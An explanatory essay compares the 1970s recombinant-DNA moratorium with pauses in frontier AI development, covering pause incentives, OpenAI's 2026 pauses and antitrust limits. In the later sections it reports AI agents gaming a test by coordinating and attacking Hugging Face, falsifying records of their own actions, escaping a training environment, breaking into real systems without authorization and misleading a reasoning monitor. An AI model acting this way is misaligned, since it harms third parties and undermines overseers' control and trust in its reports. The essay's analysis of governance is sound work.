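| Harm avoided (*H*) | $5,000 (a 0.1-point lower chance of an accident costing $5 million) | $3 billion (a 3-point lower chance of an accident costing $100 billion) |
| Penalty for continuing (*P*) | $40,000 (a one-in-five chance of discovery, which would cost $200,000 in grants and goodwill) | $1 million (California's maximum fine for breaking a published framework) |
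| Profit lost (*L*) | $20,000 (delayed papers) | $8 billion ($2 billion from the delay and $6 billion from customers who leave for rivals) |
| Result | $45,000 is more than $20,000, so it pauses | About $3 billion is less than $8 billion, so it continues |

Without the penalty, the laboratory would have continued too, since $5,000 is less than $20,000. That fits Grace's conclusion that informal social pressure sustained the moratorium. California would have to raise its fine about 5,000-fold to change the developer's decision.

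The length of the pause also matters. Suppose the developer's AI agents have just broken out of a test environment, and fixing the flaw that let them out takes two weeks. Few customers would leave in that time, so stopping might cost $200 million. If the fix lowers the chance of the $100 billion accident by one percentage point, it is worth $1 billion to the developer. A purely selfish company would therefore stop for two weeks to make the fix but refuse the six-month pause.

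Developers can also disagree about *H*. The one that feels safest has the least reason to stop, and its progress means the others would fall further behind if they stopped. When each developer decides separately, the least worried one therefore tends to determine how fast they all move.

### What changes if rivals pause too

If all the leading developers stop for the same six months, their customers have no newer model to switch to. In the example, *L* falls from $8 billion to $2 billion. Each developer still avoids $3 billion of expected harm, so each is $1 billion better off than if nobody had stopped.

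But a developer could do better still by cheating and training a new model in secret while the others waited. It would avoid the $2 billion cost of delay and might take $6 billion of business from them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

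To deter cheating in this example, the expected penalty has to exceed $5 billion. If cheaters have a 90 per cent chance of being caught, a penalty of about $5.6 billion is enough. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion, which few courts would impose.

Catching a cheat quickly also reduces what it gains, because the other developers can resume work. A cheat whose rivals find out after two weeks might gain about $460 million instead of $6 billion. That is less than the $1 billion it would have gained from a completed pause, so it has no reason to cheat even without a fine.

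Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. Semafor reported that it wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. But it rejected stopping alone, arguing that this would only change who was in the lead. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought a credible slowdown required several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

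The biologists could roughly verify compliance through scientific publishing, since a paper would have revealed a forbidden experiment. AI developers can train a model for months without telling anyone. A cloud company knows how many chips a developer rents, but may not know whether the developer is using them to train a model or to serve customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls evaluators inside the companies the key step towards making any slowdown verifiable. METR already has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If both companies changed their terms to allow it, METR might be able to tell each whether the other had stopped, but it could not check a developer that had not let it in.

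### The problem of competition law

A joint pause is also an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, which can be illegal under American competition law. People harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. In the example, each developer is only $1 billion better off under a joint pause, so expected legal costs above $1 billion would deter a developer from joining.

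A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to suppress competition. Companies often write technical safety standards together, and an agreement on how to test models would probably be much easier to defend than an agreement to stop training them.

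Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. OpenAI has promised to start building voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI begins with testing standards and leaves agreements to pause until later. The biologists did not face this legal difficulty because they had no products to withhold.

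### The six-month pause of 2023 that never happened

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly.

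No leading developer agreed to the pause. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

This is what the inequality predicts, but it is a weak test, because a company could honestly have believed that *H* was small. Amodei argues that a pause made "little sense" in 2023 because the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now, because current models offer so much to study. He is not a neutral judge, since his own company would also have had to stop in 2023.

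If Amodei is right, Berg's advice to agree on restraint early is hard to apply to AI. The biologists could make good use of a pause before they had products, because they could test gut bacteria and plan containment without doing the dangerous experiments. AI researchers may not be able to study the worst behaviour until they have models capable of it, and by then those models are earning money, so a pause would become more expensive as it became more useful.

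### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI first stopped training after its agents broke into outside companies in July 2026. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause covered new model training and lasted two weeks.

On 18 August the company announced that it was holding back some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the breach and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's own framework. The halted work included OpenAI's largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

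OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model by a few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work while Anthropic, its closest rival, carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted, days before the August announcement, that its safety measures were solid enough. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors were about to compare them.

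Another pause came a month later. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It followed a research model's escape from a restricted training environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had "additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

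OpenAI kept selling its products during the September pause. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, the pause applied only to internal development, while ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to programmers kept running. But OpenAI did abandon the training run in which the escape happened, and planned to begin a new one. According to the same report, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own containment failures.

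On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against its unauthorized behaviour. Reuters reported that the company had planned to release it in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers did not wait long for a replacement.

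#### What replaced the pauses

The biologists ended their pause by adopting containment rules, and OpenAI did something similar. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the September pause ended, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI admits it cannot yet make one as rigorous. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and says it can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

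These precautions may be better than those of the biologists, who relied partly on guesswork. But about 150 scientists debated the Asilomar rules and a public agency then took them over, whereas OpenAI wrote its own conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them.

#### Stopping after an accident and stopping before one

| Event | What prompted it | What stopped | Did rivals agree to stop? |
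|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 moratorium | A possible danger | Two types of experiment, for about seven months | Yes |
| 2023 open letter | A possible danger | Nothing at the leading developers | No |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A breach, and early signs of dangerous ability in Astra | New model training for two weeks, and some reinforcement learning | No |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An escape from a training environment | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | No |
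| GPT-6.1 Astra | Disappointing safety tests | The release of one model | No |

The biologists and their competitors all stopped because of hypothetical harm. A company that stops after an accident, by contrast, already knows what went wrong and has a reputation to repair. None of OpenAI's pauses was both prompted by hypothetical harm and matched by its competitors.

But two of OpenAI's decisions did more than fix problems that had already occurred. It held back Astra after testing showed signs of dangerous ability, and GPT-6.1 Astra after testing raised doubts about it. Neither model had caused a known accident, although the summer's breach had given OpenAI good reason to take such warnings seriously. The threshold that worried OpenAI in Astra's case came from its own framework, so at least one frontier safety framework has affected a developer's schedule when that was inconvenient.

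### Calls to slow down together

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, between OpenAI's pauses, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools were for use if slowing down ever became necessary.

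The employees were therefore not asking anyone to pause yet. Unlike the signatories of the Berg letter, they did not promise to stop work themselves. They made the pessimistic prediction themselves, writing that each company faces competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

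At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rival developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed it. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed it, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

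They had endorsed less than the word "brakes" suggests. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to admit evaluators. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers make their models safer without giving up their commercial advantage. In terms of the inequality, he was asking for help reducing *L* before his company took on the larger cost.

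The government offered little help. President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China, although he had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord set no limit on the speed of development, although the companies' leaders had called for a slower pace seventeen days earlier.

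At the end of November OpenAI came closer to proposing a joint pause. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits that would make developers stop at each threshold until they had proved their safeguards. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model has reached a threshold. A common measure would make cheating easier to define. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

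### The joint statement on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic have since acted together on a narrower danger. Their models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects computer systems. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research. The agency also wanted them to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it.

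In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, had stopped their experiments and publicized the danger.

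The statement is good evidence that two close rivals can cooperate before a danger causes known harm. It is weaker evidence that they can give up something valuable, since neither company depends on selling attacks on encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser gave a reason not to slow the research at all: nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If others are about to find the same weakness, stopping prevents little harm and may delay the defence.

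### Two readings of the 2026 pauses

Optimists can say that OpenAI has refuted the prediction. It stopped more than once and threw away a training run, even though it had revenue, strong competitors and investors to impress. Because its rivals kept working, OpenAI also accepted a commercial risk that the biologists never faced. Altman and Brockman say that stopping hurt the company's competitive position. Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead at many points.

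On the pessimistic reading, OpenAI acted as a self-interested company would under the inequality. It paused for days or weeks after losing control of its own systems, when another breach could have brought lawsuits and frightened investors, and it kept selling its products throughout. OpenAI alone chose what to stop and when to restart, and the public heard about the September pause five days after it began. The number of pauses is unclear from news reports. Condon counts September's as the second and dates the first to July, but the August announcement may have described the July pause or a separate one.

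OpenAI may also have lost less by pausing than it appeared to. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it temporarily refused new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that are not training a model can sometimes serve customers instead, so a company with more customers than it can serve loses less by pausing training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it used the idle chips to serve customers.

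The events refute the strongest version of the prediction, that competing companies never pause, but not the version that matters more for safety, that they will not stop for months because of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. No frontier developer is known to have stopped for that long over such a danger, alone or with others. The decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra come closest, but they delayed releases by only weeks.

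### What would settle the question

The inequality can explain almost any pause after the fact, because outsiders don't know what a developer expected to lose. The most useful evidence would be estimates that OpenAI made before it stopped. If its leaders expected a pause to cost the company more than it saved, they put safety ahead of profit. Those estimates could come out in a lawsuit. A company that sells shares to the public also has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, which may include further pauses.

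Rivals' records from the same weeks would help measure the cost of pausing alone. If Anthropic and Google brought their releases forward while OpenAI was paused, pausing alone is as dangerous for a company as the pessimists think. If customers stayed with OpenAI and rivals kept to their schedules, *L* may be smaller than developers fear, and developers would have less excuse for refusing a longer pause. Evaluators inside the companies could confirm when training stopped and what restarted.

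It is harder to tell whether AI developers would pause together while they can blame competition law for not doing so. The government could remove that excuse by legally permitting them to agree on a threshold for pausing, a common stopping time and an outside body to check compliance. If they then stopped a profitable line of development for several months, they would show that rivals with revenue at stake can pause, despite pessimists' doubts, whereas carrying on would show that competition law was not the main obstacle.

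## Where the comparison between biotechnology and AI fails

People who doubt the comparison often first point to differences in who does the work. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts the university scientists of the 1970s, who collaborated, with AI developers, who work for rival companies and keep their methods secret. The contrast is weaker when biotechnology companies are included. But the two technologies also differ in how dangerous they are, how fast they change, and how much money and military power depend on them. Most of these differences make self-governance harder for AI developers, though a few make it easier.

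### RAND's table of four technologies

Vermeer's report for RAND lists the characteristics that mattered most for governing four earlier technologies.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
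| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table has no column for AI because the answers depend on how AI develops. Vermeer concludes that no past technology is a perfect analogue for AI, and quotes the researcher Matthijs Maas's warning that half of history's lessons are wrong "but we don't know which half".

For frontier AI in late 2026, all four answers would probably be "yes", as they are for nuclear technology. For genetic engineering, only two are "yes", and the "no" for military uses is doubtful because Soviet weapons scientists used recombinant DNA. Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject, partly because they are prohibited internationally.

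The genetic engineering column covers only policy at the time of Asilomar, as a footnote states. The report then skips to human embryo editing, leaving out the industry that developed in between. It can therefore help predict whether researchers will agree to pause, but it provides little evidence about whether companies follow voluntary rules or capture their regulators.

### Recombinant DNA came to look safer, but AI has not

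By 1982 biologists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm, whereas in 2026 AI developers reported that their own models had broken into other organizations' computers.

The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the messages were about how to cheat on the test. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

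Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained false entries, all small in scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied one week of activity. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or a later break-in to its own systems. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

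In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It now concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, also took unauthorized actions online during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

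These incidents do not show that AI is about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempts at concealment and no aims beyond the assigned tasks. The models ran without their usual safeguards, in exercises that required hacking. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models.

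Still, biologists deliberately gave *E. coli* K-12 dangerous genes and it remained harmless, whereas the AI models broke into real systems when nobody wanted them to. This difference weakens the hopeful prediction that developers can start with strict rules and safely relax them as they learn more. If developers base their rules on evidence, they should now be tightening them.

Vermeer predicted that a moratorium on AI research would fail without agreement on the risks, but added that an incident might change this by making the public starkly aware of them. After the summer's intrusions, OpenAI paused some of its training and several company heads called for slower development, but the developers did not stop together. A more harmful incident might have a stronger effect.

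### Containing organisms and containing software

A stolen AI model, like an escaped bacterium, can be copied and cannot be recalled. Biologists guarded against escape partly by using weakened bacteria that needed laboratory nutrients. Frontier models similarly need large numbers of expensive chips to run, but that protection will shrink as chips improve and developers get the same abilities from smaller models.

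Governments have struggled to control software before. Vermeer writes that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, yet determined users still obtained it. He advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that relies on controlling the distribution of model weights. A voluntary scheme that half the companies join, as in biotechnology, would therefore protect poorly against theft, because thieves could take a model from a company that had not joined.

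Fixed containment levels like P1 to P4 are also a less reliable substitute for a pause in AI than they were in biology. Unlike a bacterium, an AI agent trying to complete a task may search for weaknesses in its surroundings, and a more capable agent may find weaknesses that an earlier one missed. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

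One advantage of software is that computers can record almost everything a model does. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of further intrusions and found none of similar or worse severity. A biologist who had poured a culture down the sink had no such record to search. If AI developers chose to share their records, they could give outside auditors better evidence than any biosafety committee had.

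### Narrow products and general-purpose models

A bacterium engineered to make insulin has one purpose. Scientists could calculate what would happen if it colonized someone's gut, and the FDA could judge the insulin as a treatment for one disease. A frontier model has no such specific purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to misuse Claude in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biology.

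An approval test is much harder to design for a product like this. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal the potential for such serious misbehaviour. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. According to the company, building tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

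The 1986 framework assigned engineered products to agencies by use. Existing agencies can likewise regulate a medical device or a pesticide-spraying drone that runs on an AI model, but this leaves nobody responsible for the model itself. Approval before sale would also come too late for some dangers, such as the 2026 intrusions, which happened during testing. The FDA's power over clinical trials is a closer parallel, because it applies while a company is still experimenting.

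Product regulation is less likely to fill the gaps that self-governance leaves in AI than the history of biotechnology might suggest, because AI models are general-purpose. More therefore depends on developers' own rules until Congress passes a new law. The models' generality also makes regulatory capture harder to detect. Researchers could look for favouritism in thousands of similar applications for crop trials, but they would have far fewer decisions to compare with a handful of AI developers releasing a few models a year.

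### The speed of AI development

The federal government took about twelve years to get from the Berg letter to the 1986 framework. AI developers and their regulators may not have that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would nearly quadruple during a pause as long as the 1974 moratorium and grow about 300-fold in the two and a half years between the NIH's first Guidelines and their first revision.

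AI also speeds up the research that improves it. Recombinant DNA helped biologists to study recombinant DNA, as the discovery of introns showed, but it did not automate their work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The twofold estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

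Even at the lower figures, a developer that pauses while its rivals continue loses more of its lead each month than it would in a slower field. The pace also makes it less likely that a slow advisory committee or legislature will catch up in time. Self-governance has the advantage of speed, because a company can change its own rules in days, but the company can loosen them as easily as tighten them.

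### The scale of capital

Genentech started with $100,000 from an investment firm. In 1980, it and three other leading biotechnology companies were together worth a little over $500 million on paper, or roughly $2 billion in today's money. In September 2026, according to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in a single private funding round, about fifteen times the combined value of those four companies, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

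A developer that raises $30 billion can easily pay for safety staff, audits and better monitoring. But raising that much also makes it harder to stop, because investors have paid for growth that a long pause would delay. The biotechnology companies that registered with the NIH had a good record, so there is reason to expect AI developers to accept inexpensive rules, but that record is a poor guide to whether they will accept expensive ones. Wright's view that commercial interests weaken scientists' restraint probably applies more strongly to AI than it did to biology.

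### Military and international rivalry

Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and Vermeer notes that they joined the consensus. One of them reportedly said that a politically divided world could still hold "an undivided scientific community". The Soviet weapons programme nevertheless went on to use recombinant DNA techniques in secret. Even in biology, then, agreement among scientists did not bind a government that wanted weapons.

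The organizers of Asilomar could leave weapons off the agenda more easily because governments had already negotiated a treaty against biological weapons in 1972. No comparable treaty covers military AI. Governments also expect AI to bring wider military and economic advantages than anyone expected from engineered bacteria in 1975. Amodei gives rivalry between states as one reason for rejecting a complete pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

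Rivalry between the United States and China makes an international pause on AI less likely than the 1974 moratorium would suggest. It also lets companies argue persuasively, whether or not they believe it, that strict rules would help China. But it gives governments more reason to supervise AI developers than they had to supervise most biotechnology companies, and companies have a harder time capturing officials who see their product as a matter of national security. The two countries can still cooperate on narrow problems, and have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei supports.

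### Features that favour AI developers

The United States had 403 specialist biotechnology companies by 1988. Only six companies signed the White House safety accord of September 2026, but they included most of the leading American AI developers. Basu lists the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Members of a small group can negotiate more easily and watch each other more closely, which strengthens the case for a joint pause, although no Chinese developer signed. The small number also makes regulatory capture easier, since a few companies can agree on what to ask of the government.

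Advanced chips are costly and fairly easy to trace, which gives governments and cloud companies a means of enforcement that nobody had over plasmids. But Vermeer warns that this control may disappear if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers. In that case, developers and governments would have only a limited time to use it.

Competition for staff may help as well. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, soon become much more interested in the practice. Nobody outside the companies has tested this claim, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and some of them care about safety. It weakens the prediction that competition always lowers standards.

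The heads of AI companies have also warned the public about their own products. Monsanto's executives asked for regulation to reassure customers, not because they thought their crops might cause a catastrophe. Amodei, however, wrote in September that AI carries serious risks, that commercial incentives can make them worse, and that developers must slow down. Basu reports that Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list many dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the public essays are stronger evidence.

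These warnings count against the most sceptical view, that experts avoid discussing dangers that would invite outsiders to take control. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf also asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. A company that issues warnings may still ignore its own staff. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

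### Why the history is still useful

Despite these differences, biotechnology may still offer AI developers some lessons, but not ones that depend on the hazard. The early fears about recombinant DNA proved exaggerated because of how E. coli K-12 and its plasmids behave, which is no evidence either way about whether fears about AI are exaggerated. Nor does the success of biological containment show that AI developers can contain their models.

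Lessons about incentives carry over better because they depend on people and institutions. Pollack suspected that he would have found excuses for the technique if his own research had needed it. An AI researcher whose salary and shares depend on the next model has at least as much reason to find excuses. In both fields, advisers need information that companies would rather keep private, and companies can look for legal ways around rules that slow them down. Larger sums of money and faster competition should make most of these pressures stronger in AI.

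The two kinds of lesson are sometimes hard to separate. Companies' biosafety committees rarely refused a proposal in the 1980s, but this may have been because most of the research was safe, not because the committees were lenient. One way to check a lesson is to ask whether it would still hold if recombinant DNA had turned out to be dangerous. Califano's decision to keep the Guidelines voluntary for companies passes this test because it did not rest on evidence about safety. The finding that registered companies complied well may not pass, since nobody knows whether they would have followed rules that made them give up a valuable product.

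Gene therapy is an especially useful case because the danger was real. Even after Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, the biotechnology industry's trade association opposed making all reports of serious adverse events public.
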